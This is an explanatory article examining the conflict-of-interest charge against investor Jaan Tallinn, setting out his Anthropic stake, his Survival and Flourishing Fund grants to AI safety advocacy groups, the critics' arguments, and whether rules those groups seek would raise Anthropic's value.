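# Jaan Tallinn's Anthropic stake and his funding of AI safety advocacy: the conflict-of-interest charge

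## The charge, who has made it, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, and one of the founding engineers of the internet-calling company Skype. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) reported that he put his fortune from Skype's 2009 sale into AI companies because he believed the technology was a threat. One of them was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, a start-up's first large investment round. The stake he bought has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026).

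Tallinn also gives money away, much of it through a grant programme called the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). His grantees include AI safety advocacy groups, which try to change public opinion or law. Some groups want licences or outside testing for advanced models, and others want an immediate halt to work on AI that would surpass human intelligence. Tallinn co-founded one of the best-known advocacy groups, the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In December 2026 he told the BBC that AI training should pause (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

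Critics call it a conflict of interest for Tallinn to hold a stake in Anthropic while funding AI safety advocacy. If governments adopt the rules his grantees ask for, and those rules help Anthropic, his giving could make him richer.

### What a conflict of interest is

In *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, an expert committee gave a standard definition from medicine. It defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the person's role commits them to serve, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a piece of research. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate. Conflict-of-interest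 policies concentrate on money because outsiders can measure it, and the committee did not claim that money corrupts people more than ambition does. Influence is undue when the secondary interest has inappropriate weight in a decision. The committee set no numerical threshold and left this to judgement in context.

A doctor who owns shares in a drug maker and prescribes its pills has a conflict of interest, even if the drug is the best on the market and she never thinks of her shares while writing a prescription. Her patients' health is the primary interest, and the return on her shares is the secondary one. The committee wrote that a conflict exists "whether or not a particular individual or institution is actually influenced".

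Graver accusations against the same doctor would need further facts:

- **Bias** would require evidence that she prescribes the company's drug where a rival product suits the patient better.
- **Corruption** would mean that she knowingly put her shares ahead of her patients, or accepted them in return for prescriptions.
- **Hypocrisy** is a gap between words and conduct, as when she warns patients off a drug that she takes herself. It need not involve money.
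- **Regulatory capture** is the bending of regulation to serve the companies it should restrain. The drug maker could capture its regulator without this doctor's help, and she would have a conflict even if the regulator were beyond reproach. In arguments about AI, critics also use the phrase for rules that shut out a leading company's rivals.

People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that they are honest, or that money was not their motive. In work on conflicts in government summarised by Harvard's Ash Center, Archon Fung and Dennis Thompson count both replies as mistakes. Neither removes the risk, since the public cannot inspect anyone's motives and officials may deceive themselves about their own. The medical committee answered a related defence, "judge my decision and not my finances", by pointing out that many people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can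 may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

Fung and Thompson also warn against seeing conflicts everywhere. They give the example of an education economist whom the rules kept from working on federal student loan policy because she still had student debt, as tens of millions of Americans do.

The medical definition does not fit Tallinn exactly. He is neither a doctor nor a public official, and anyone may spend their own money promoting their own opinions. The concept applies where other people rely on his judgement or his grantees', for example when a group he funds briefs a legislator or grades a company's safety practices. The primary interest there is an honest assessment of what would make AI safer. Tallinn's secondary interest is the value of his stake, and a grantee's is its next grant. Either could interfere with that assessment. A grantee might protect its next grant by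 avoiding whatever it thinks would displease him, even if he had never mentioned Anthropic.

### The charge, premise by premise

Set out in full, the charge has four premises and, as its fifth step, a conclusion:

1. Tallinn holds a valuable stake in Anthropic.
2. He funds groups that seek rules on AI.
3. Those rules would raise the value of the stake.
4. This interest could sway his judgement or that of his grantees.
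5. Their advocacy therefore deserves less trust.

Documents can establish the stake and the grants. The claim that the rules would raise the stake's value is a forecast, and it may be true of some rules and not others. A licensing scheme, a reporting duty and a training moratorium (a halt to training new, more capable models while existing ones stay in use) might affect Anthropic differently. Much of the dispute depends on this forecast, because if the rules would leave Anthropic no better off, the stake gives Tallinn no financial reason to campaign for them.

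Whether the interest could sway anyone is a judgement about risk. How much to trust the advocates is also a judgement, and a lawmaker might ask for disclosure, seek a second opinion or disregard the group altogether. That judgement concerns the advocates rather than their arguments, because the strength of a case for outside testing of AI models does not depend on who paid for it.

A stake in Anthropic could also lead its owner to go easy on the company. On the online forum LessWrong, in a discussion headed *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one commenter gave avoiding a conflict of interest as a reason for not investing in Anthropic, worrying that a stake would bias their thought and speech in the company's favour. Critics have accused the donors both of going easy on Anthropic and of campaigning for rules that profit it, but each charge needs its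 own evidence.

### How the charge developed

The fullest early version of the charge concerned a different donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker he and his wife Cari Tuna finance. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in a programme that places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft laws on topics where their backers could gain, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a licensing regime would entrench the companies able to cope with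 it. Politico counted Anthropic among the likely winners and reported that Moskovitz had joined its 2021 investment round.

Politico's report contains every premise of the charge in substance, but it applies them to Moskovitz and does not name Tallinn. Politico also printed the replies. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, denied that money motivated its funders or grantees and said that the rules would weigh most heavily on the richest labs. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Among the critics, Raji had a rival agenda rather than a financial interest. She wanted Congress to deal with the harms of AI systems already in use, so she was competing with Open Philanthropy's grantees for lawmakers' attention.

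Two months later, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, examined the funding of the whole field. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's alarm about AI, she calculated that organisations in the effective altruism movement had spent half a billion dollars on the "existential risk" field since 2014. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many give priority to preventing human extinction.) Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money, and she listed the SFF among the smaller sources. She named Tallinn as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute but did not mention his Anthropic shares, so her article contains little of the charge beyond the premise about funding.

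Weiss-Blatt's later Techdirt article, *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, added that the movement was lobbying for strict licensing and limits on open-source models, and pointed readers to a Politico report on "AI doomsayers funded by billionaires". It accused effective altruists of misleading recruits and donors about their real priorities. That is an accusation of deception, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone in the movement owns shares. Weiss-Blatt has a professional interest of her own, since her newsletter is devoted to criticizing AI alarm.

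Tallinn's investments became part of the argument in June 2024, when Salon (2024) used him as its first example of people who warn of catastrophe while speeding up the race to build powerful AI. It is fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it, but this charge of hypocrisy does not depend on whether he makes money from regulation.

By November 2025 Weiss-Blatt's estimate had grown to more than $1 billion, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had cited her work in a post blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the post and lists the donors Weiss-Blatt had identified: Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX. Sacks was alleging paid propaganda. He had separately accused Anthropic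 of pursuing regulatory capture, which Gizmodo covered. Together, the two accusations come close to the conflict-of-interest charge, though Roytburg does not report that Sacks combined them against Tallinn.

Sacks, who came from venture capital, had interests of his own. His firm, Craft Ventures, did not immediately respond to Roytburg's request for comment. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told her that the claim that AI is a serious risk is not refuted by the fact that some wealthy people agree with it. His argument applies to critics who object only to the donors' wealth, and does not address the narrower complaint about what a particular donor stands to gain.

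During the 2026 midterm campaign, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump took up the accusation. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that these committees accused AI safety "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The article itself added that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company. Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Tallinn did not respond. Anthropic's position was that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

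Of the critics, the super PACs' backers have the most obvious interest, because Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic and would also be subject to the rules in question. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, told the newspaper that advocates were not raising the alarm to help the labs. But he saw a danger that many in the movement were "too cozy" with AI companies and too slow to propose measures that would hurt them.

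Kokotajlo's worry resembles the version of the charge that concerns Tallinn most directly. In mid-2026 the newsletter Inside the Black Box published *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, on the finances of groups that monitor AI companies. One of them, SaferAI, rates companies' safety practices and consistently ranks Anthropic first. Its primary funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A and may attend Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The newsletter compared this with a drug company's early investor paying for the institute that evaluates the drug. It noted that SaferAI had lowered Anthropic's score three times, but argued that the arrangement needed disclosure however critical the ratings were.

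That argument names Tallinn and closely follows the medical definition, covering his stake, a grant and the risk to the grantee's judgement. It is about the possibility of a lenient rating, so it doesn't include the claim that new rules would raise the value of his shares.

Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), went furthest, calling in September 2026 for a congressional investigation of what he described as Anthropic's "regulatory capture machine". By his account, Moskovitz had placed Anthropic shares in his foundation, Good Ventures, and their value had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. The foundation finances METR, which tests frontier models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. Bass concluded that the same pool of money was being used to sell both the fear of AI and the remedy, and that both organisations depended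 on Anthropic not failing. He declared no financial interest in the matter.

This is nearly the whole charge, but it is again based on Moskovitz's shares, and the opening post that sets it out does not mention Tallinn. The part about METR is also open to dispute. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR deliberately moved away from Open Philanthropy's money and that its current donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts. Bass says the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll", but his own evidence concerns grants from a shareholder's foundation.

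### How claims about Moskovitz attach to Tallinn

Tallinn and Moskovitz invested separately in Anthropic in the same funding round. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several others took part, according to a reference page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

The confusion between the two men comes from lists that name them together, though none of the critics described here mistakes one for the other. Weiss-Blatt's list of donors includes both, as does The Philadelphia Inquirer's sentence about early investors. *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, groups them with Bankman-Fried as billionaires who have put hundreds of millions of dollars into the field, with no breakdown by donor.

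Overlapping grants add to the confusion between Tallinn and Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names both Open Philanthropy and the SFF as funders of the Tarbell Center's fellowships for journalists, while The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* traces the money behind the same fellowships to Moskovitz. Someone who reads several of these pieces could easily conclude that Tallinn has a $7.7 billion holding and pays for advisers in Congress, but both claims are about Moskovitz.

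The difference affects the strength of the charge. Weiss-Blatt called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor, so the group's total donations show little about how much Tallinn gave. If Bass is right, Moskovitz's shares belong to a foundation, and a rise in their price funds more grants. That doesn't establish whether the same is true of Tallinn's shares, which matters to any claim that regulation would enrich him personally. Other facts count against Tallinn in particular: he led the investment round, took the observer's seat on Anthropic's board, and is the main funder of an organisation that grades the company.

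## What Tallinn owns in Anthropic and which groups his money supports

Tallinn owns a large stake in Anthropic and funds AI safety advocacy, so the first two premises of the charge are true. His grants are much better documented than his stake. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the grants it recommends to him, with amounts, while journalists have only estimated the size of his shareholding.

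### How he acquired the stake

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in May 2021 and joined its $580 million Series B in April 2022. A lead investor normally negotiates a round's terms and writes the largest cheque, and others supply the rest. Forbes estimated in November 2026 that Tallinn had put about $60 million into the company. By that estimate, he provided less than half of the Series A, even if all of his money went into it. His part in the Series B cannot have been large, because the crypto exchange FTX supplied $500 million of it, according to a funding history by Galileo Research (2026).

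By the same history's estimates, Anthropic was worth $550 million at the first round and about $4 billion at the second. At those valuations, a dollar invested in 2021 bought about seven times as much of the company as one invested eleven months later.

### What the stake is worth

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 each. Trading opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). At the closing price, Forbes valued Tallinn's stake at $18.3 billion, about 300 times what he had invested. That estimate implies a stake of roughly 188 million shares ($18.3 billion divided by $97.17).

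The share price has moved a good deal since. Fortune's December 2026 article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* put it about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, or around $120. If Tallinn has sold nothing, his 188 million shares would have been worth:

| Moment | Share price | Value of 188 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $15.6 billion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $21.0 billion |
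| First-day close | $97.17 | $18.3 billion |
| 4 December | about $120 | about $22.6 billion |

Tallinn's holding is about 1% of Anthropic, based on the Associated Press's figure of roughly $1.75 trillion for the company's value at the first-day close. Cameron puts the closing value at $1.27 trillion, which would make the holding 1.4%. The AP's figure fits better with the $2 trillion that Anthropic briefly reached earlier that day, when its shares traded above $111.

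No one owns a very large share of Anthropic by the standards of a young company, so one per cent is a relatively large stake. Its seven co-founders have about 240 million shares each, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). FutureSearch, citing the final prospectus, gives 240.8 million for one of them, Tom Brown. If Forbes is right, Tallinn has nearly four-fifths as many shares as a founder.

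In September 2026 the Estonian business daily Äripäev put Tallinn far ahead of everyone else on its annual rich list, with €10.3 billion. It was the first year the list had counted his Anthropic shares, according to *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции* (2026), an article in Деловые ведомости, Äripäev's Russian-language sister paper. Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) reported that the estimate rose to €15.5 billion after Anthropic set its offer price. Forbes's share count is consistent with that estimate, since at $83 a share the stake would have been worth about €13.5 billion, leaving about €2 billion for his other assets.

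Anthropic therefore accounts for most of his fortune, perhaps 85% to 90%. In a radio programme by Äripäev (2026), the list's compilers discussed whether he might have €25–30 billion in 2027. One of them, Raivo Sormunen, said this depended on Anthropic's share price.

For the conflict-of-interest charge, the exact value of Tallinn's stake matters less than how much it changes with Anthropic's share price. Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $188 million to the stake, so a rise of 18 cents would add as much as the $34.3 million in grants that SFF recommended in its whole 2025 round. A new law that slightly helped or hurt Anthropic's prospects could therefore raise or lower the value of his stake by more than a year of SFF grants.

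### Why the shareholding is an estimate

American securities rules require a company's prospectus to list the shares held by its directors, its top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock. That is why reporters could give precise figures for the founders' holdings. An outside investor with about 1% is well below the threshold, so Anthropic did not have to report Tallinn's holding unless he was selling shares in the offering.

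Sales can also go undisclosed, because investors in private companies can often sell shares privately before an IPO without public notice. Early shareholders usually promise the banks running an IPO that they will hold their shares for a set period, commonly 180 days. If a standard 180-day lock-up binds Tallinn, he cannot sell on the open market until mid-May 2027. After that, an outside shareholder with a stake the size of his can generally sell without telling the public. If Forbes's count included shares he has since sold or given away, the values in the table are an upper limit.

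### His role at the company

Tallinn is not a director of Anthropic, although some accounts place him on its board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes him as a board observer. Unlike a director, an observer does not vote on the company's decisions or owe it legal duties. Observers usually see confidential papers and hear the board's discussions, so the position can still bring information and some informal influence.

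The two roles are easy to mix up. A New York Times article of 19 November 2026 about Moskovitz describes him as a former board observer and explains the term as "a nonvoting board member". *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes the article at length.

The evidence that Tallinn held an observer seat is weaker, because it comes only from the newsletter. Both men may have held one, or the newsletter may have confused Tallinn with Moskovitz. It is also unclear whether Tallinn has any formal position now that Anthropic is a listed company. His shares are enough to make the case that he has a conflict of interest, even if he has no formal position.

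### How SFF decides who gets his money

SFF does not work like a foundation whose staff choose the grants. It convenes a temporary panel of assessors, called recommenders, and runs their opinions through software. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the method, which it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". In the 2025 round Tallinn was the only funder, and it went as follows:

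1. Organisations applied. Some received a "speculation grant", an early award made before the panel had finished its work.
2. Twelve recommenders assessed the applications. Six worked on a main track and three each on tracks devoted to fairness and freedom.
3. For each applicant, a recommender drew up a marginal utility function, which is an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do given how much the group already has. The recommenders discussed these estimates and revised them.
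4. Tallinn drew up functions of the same kind for the recommenders, setting how much he valued letting each of them direct his money.
5. The software simulated many ways of dividing the budget among the recommenders and turned the results into an amount for each applicant. It also included an artificial recommender whose opinions were the average of everyone else's.
6. Tallinn made final adjustments.

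Suppose a recommender thinks a small research group badly needs $100,000 to hire someone but could do little with more. The function for that group starts high and drops steeply after $100,000. The rest of the recommender's share of the budget then goes to other applicants, where it would do more good.

The process is designed to favour groups that at least one recommender is excited to fund over groups that everyone mildly likes, so a few recommenders can direct a lot of money. The three freedom-track recommenders accounted for $14 million of the 2025 total, although SFF had expected $2–4 million from that track. The six on the main track accounted for $15 million.

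Tallinn influences the result by deciding how much weight to give each recommender and by adjusting the amounts at the end. He can also fund groups that the process did not endorse. SFF describes the assessors as independent and says the funders' priorities play "a guiding role", according to a copy of its home page kept by Longterm Wiki. SFF publishes the final amounts but not the amounts before his adjustments, so outsiders cannot tell how often he overrules the panel.

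Two of the six main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received a recommendation of $1.6 million. Nearly all of that came from the freedom track, on which neither of them served, and $46,000 came from the main track.

Lightspeed Grants was a separate programme that Tallinn funded in 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, set it up to give applicants faster decisions. (The programme has no connection with Lightspeed Venture Partners, an investment firm that has backed Anthropic.) At Tallinn's request, SFF included the programme's grants in its second round of 2023. They made up $9.62 million of that round's $21.29 million, according to SFF text reproduced by Granted AI.

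### How much he gives, and to whom

SFF has grown quickly. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists the fund's revenue as $1.9 million in 2019 and $5.7 million in 2020, and the total it had raised by 2025 as $152 million. The fund has had other funders, so these figures do not measure Tallinn's giving alone.

Tallinn's giving is easier to determine for the 2025 round because he was its only funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had planned to recommend $10–20 million but recommended $34.33 million. About $9.7 million of that was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the recipient groups raised money from other donors. SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million in total, because some early awards exceeded the final recommendations. If no group had raised any matching money, the total would have been about $25 million.

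*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, classified recipients based on their websites and assigned 86% of the funding to AI and 7% to biological risks. These figures don't show how much went to advocacy, because the AI category would include both mathematical research on how AI systems learn and a lobbyist's work drafting a bill.

Most of the larger AI grantees can be grouped by their main activity:

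| Main activity | Grantees recommended $500,000 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | PIBBSS ($1.01m), FAR AI ($0.92m), ACS Research ($0.71m), Eisenstat Research Program ($0.59m), METR ($0.55m) | $3.8m |
| Policy research | RAND's technology and security centre ($1.02m), Foundation for American Innovation ($0.78m), Centre for the Governance of AI ($0.76m), Oxford China Policy Lab ($0.72m), Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ($0.57m), Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($0.57m) | $4.4m |
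| Advocacy or lobbying | AI Policy Institute ($1.64m), Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($0.77m), Encode ($0.52m) | $2.9m |
| Research combined with public persuasion | AI Futures Project ($2.04m), MIRI ($1.61m), Palisade Research ($1.13m), CivAI ($0.60m) | $5.4m |

A few large grantees fit none of these groups, including Lightcone, the forecasting site Metaculus and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

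On a narrow count, advocacy received $3.3 million, or about 10% of the 2025 round. This went to the three advocacy groups in the table and the smaller Secure AI Project, which works on legislation. A broader count comes to $9.3 million, or about 27%. It adds the Center for Humane Technology and a small legal advocacy group, as well as groups that mix research and persuasion, such as MIRI, which publishes technical work and also campaigns for a halt to AI development.

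A critic could fairly include the policy researchers, who also hope to influence legislation, which would raise the share to 40%. These figures are estimates because SFF gave nearly all the money as general support, which grantees can spend on research papers or meetings with senators. SFF's list doesn't show how they spent it.

Without the matching pledges, the broad count falls slightly, to about a quarter of the remaining money. The narrow count rises to about 13%, because none of the four advocacy groups appears in SFF's table of matching pledges.

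Some of the money went to organisations that assess or report on AI companies, including Anthropic. SaferAI, the main example in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, was recommended for $311,000, of which $111,000 was conditional on matching. AI Lab Watch, which tracks the labs' safety practices, was recommended for $371,000, METR for $548,000 and the Tarbell Center for $783,000. Kevin Bass's complaint about METR and the Tarbell Center concerned Moskovitz's money, but a version of it applies to Tallinn on a much smaller scale.

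### The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety

The two best-known groups associated with Tallinn are the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Tallinn appears to provide less of the institute's funding than his prominence might suggest. The institute is not among the 2025 recommendations, and its largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, who gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. Tallinn could still have supported it directly or in other years.

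In 2025, SFF recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, but the center had already been awarded a speculation grant of $433,911, and under SFF's rules the larger amount stood. SFF separately recommended $772,000 for the center's lobbying arm, the Action Fund, bringing the two groups' total for the round to about $1.2 million. Calculating Tallinn's share of their budgets would require knowing their income for the same period and any gifts he made outside SFF.

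### What the public can and cannot see

SFF discloses the grants made through it well. Each entry on the 2025 list names Tallinn as the source and gives the recipient, the amount, the purpose and how much each track contributed. SFF warns that the list might be incomplete, but the entries add up to the announced total of $34.3 million, so no sizeable recommendation is missing. Nine of the twelve recommenders agreed to be named. SFF also marks recommendations that a recommender publicly opposed. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) lists what the panel would have funded with more money, to help grantees find other donors.

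The recommended grants may not all have been paid, though. SFF notes that Tallinn might not complete a grant if it proved too difficult to arrange. The announcement also came out before the deadlines for matching money, so it doesn't show how much of that money the grantees claimed.

Gifts outside SFF are harder to trace. American charities must publish annual tax returns, but they and lobbying organisations such as the Action Fund can generally withhold donors' names from the public copy. Unless Tallinn or the group that receives a private gift announces it, legislators the group briefs have no reliable way to find out about it.

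## Whether the rules these groups want would make Anthropic more valuable

Some of the rules would probably help Anthropic a little, and others would probably cost it a great deal. Disclosure laws and licensing are the most likely to help, because they would burden Anthropic less than its smaller rivals, and a long training moratorium is the most likely to hurt. These are forecasts, and they can't be checked against the stock market's reaction when California debated its AI bills, because Anthropic had no public share price before November 2026.

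### How regulation can help a leading company

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each stand to lose a little. Later writing on regulatory capture builds on this argument.

A rule that applies equally to every company can still favour large ones. Suppose a law requires audits and a compliance team that cost $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%.

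Rules can also burden developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. These developers cannot recall a copy or watch how people use it, so a duty to monitor or shut down a model is hard for them to meet. Anthropic, by contrast, sells access to Claude without releasing the model. Regulation may also steer customers toward Anthropic. A bank that has to justify its choice of AI supplier might prefer one known for safety testing, a reputation Anthropic has cultivated.

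A rule that helps a company against its rivals can still lower the company's value by shrinking the whole market. If a law raised Anthropic's share of the industry's total profits by a tenth but cut the total by a fifth, the company would earn 12% less (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88).

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how such rules win support. His "bootleggers and Baptists" model takes its name from bans on Sunday liquor sales in the American South. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were closed, without the two groups ever having to meet. Who profits from a rule often depends on its details. American clean-air rules of the late 1970s, for example, required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, but the scrubber requirement also protected eastern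 mines that produced high-sulphur coal.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies. He suspected that many people who receive salaries or grants to spread alarm are bootleggers too. Andreessen also has an interest, because his firm invests in start-ups that such rules could burden.

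In Yandle's terms, Tallinn could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, someone who sincerely believes in the rules and owns part of a company that profits from them. Yandle's model applies whether or not Tallinn is sincere, but only if the rules would help Anthropic.

### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

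Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and persuaded it that a federal standard was needed, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in a statement that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

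Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic alone had caused the state laws. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, but OpenAI also spent heavily.

Lobbying totals do not include the advocacy groups' spending. Two of the three organisations that sponsored the California law, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are Tallinn's grantees. A critic could therefore argue that an Anthropic shareholder helped pay for the campaign even if the company did not.

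### Which grantees want which rules

The table combines figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list with the groups' public positions, because the list does not record which rules each group supports. The amounts are Tallinn's share of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds, including matching pledges. All the money was for general support rather than for a particular bill.

| Rule | Grantees that backed it | Recommended from Tallinn |
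|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $2.39m |
| | Encode | $0.57m |
| SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | Encode | as above |
| | Secure AI Project | $0.38m |
| Licensing | Center for AI Policy | $0.29m |
| Strict limits on training compute | MIRI | $1.66m |
| Training moratorium | PauseAI Global | $1.02m |
| | MIRI | as above |

The 2026 round, in which Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder, looks different from the previous two. It included nothing for the Action Fund, Encode or the Secure AI Project. The largest new advocacy grantee was PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a moratorium and appears in neither earlier round. Moskovitz gave it $480,000 in addition to Tallinn's money. The other groups may not have applied, or may have received money from Tallinn by another route. Still, within SFF's main round, Tallinn's money moved away from the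 sponsors of laws that Anthropic could tolerate and towards a group that wants to stop the company's most important work.

### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down the models they controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued developers that broke the rules.

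Anthropic told legislators in July 2024 that it would support California's SB 1047 only if they amended it. It wanted the state to focus on companies whose models had caused a catastrophe, and to give up most of its power to punish companies before one happened. Legislators accepted many of its suggestions. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Gizmodo says that Anthropic opposed the bill, which is closer to the company's position in July than in August.

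Very few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would have fallen on Anthropic's large competitors. Meta had the most to fear, because it released open models and would have remained responsible for many of the versions that other people modified. Anthropic already had a written safety policy. The bill would probably have helped it slightly against Meta but also exposed it to lawsuits, so the net effect on its value could have been slightly positive or slightly negative. If the original bill had clearly benefited Anthropic, the company would have had little reason to weaken it. A critic could answer that the businesses that profit from a regulation, which Yandle called bootleggers, also care about its details.

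SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Amodei has said the company preferred transparency rules because nobody yet knew exactly what form the risks would take, so heavier legislation might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

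SB 53 probably raises Anthropic's value, but by very little. Complying costs Anthropic little because it already published much of what the law requires, and competitors now have to do the same. OpenAI said it was pleased with the law and Meta called it a step in the right direction, so neither seems to have regarded it as a serious handicap.

### Licensing and liability

Under a licensing regime, a company would need government permission to train or release an advanced model. The Center for AI Policy drafted a federal bill of this kind in 2024. The capture argument is strongest for licensing, because new companies would need a regulator's approval before they could compete, and established labs would have the lawyers, safety staff and government contacts to get it first. Anthropic has not campaigned for anything called a licence, although Amodei now wants governments to be able to block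 risky training.

A regulator that issues licenses could also refuse one to Anthropic. Dina reports that the Trump administration stopped the public release of one of the company's most advanced models. Licensing would probably raise Anthropic's value if the regulator treated the company well, but Anthropic would risk heavy losses otherwise.

Some of Tallinn's other funding suggests that he isn't trying to entrench a few labs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked applicants to the freedom track of its 2026 round how to avoid concentrations of authority in corporations as well as governments. A licensing law could still concentrate the industry, even if its supporters didn't intend it to.

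Liability rules would make developers pay for harm their models cause. The sponsors of SB 1047 supported a version of such rules. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which Tallinn has backed with about $890,000 in recommended grants over the three rounds, works on similar questions. Anthropic's proposed amendments to SB 1047 also relied on liability after a catastrophe, and the quality of a company's safety plan would have counted in its defence.

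Strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, would cost Anthropic more as its sales grew. Anthropic would also be worth suing, while a small developer could go bankrupt before paying its victims. Makers of open models might be hurt more, because they cannot control how people use their models. Strict liability would probably lower Anthropic's value, unless it drove many open models off the market.

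### Limits on computing power

Tallinn was interested in this kind of rule before he had a stake in Anthropic. Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, a 2019 interview that takes its headline from his words, appeared two years before the company's Series A. In 2024 he was the main funder of a programme on "flexHEGs", devices attached to AI chips that could enforce such limits by proving how the chips were being used or restricting that use. His share of four project grants came to about $2.7 million.

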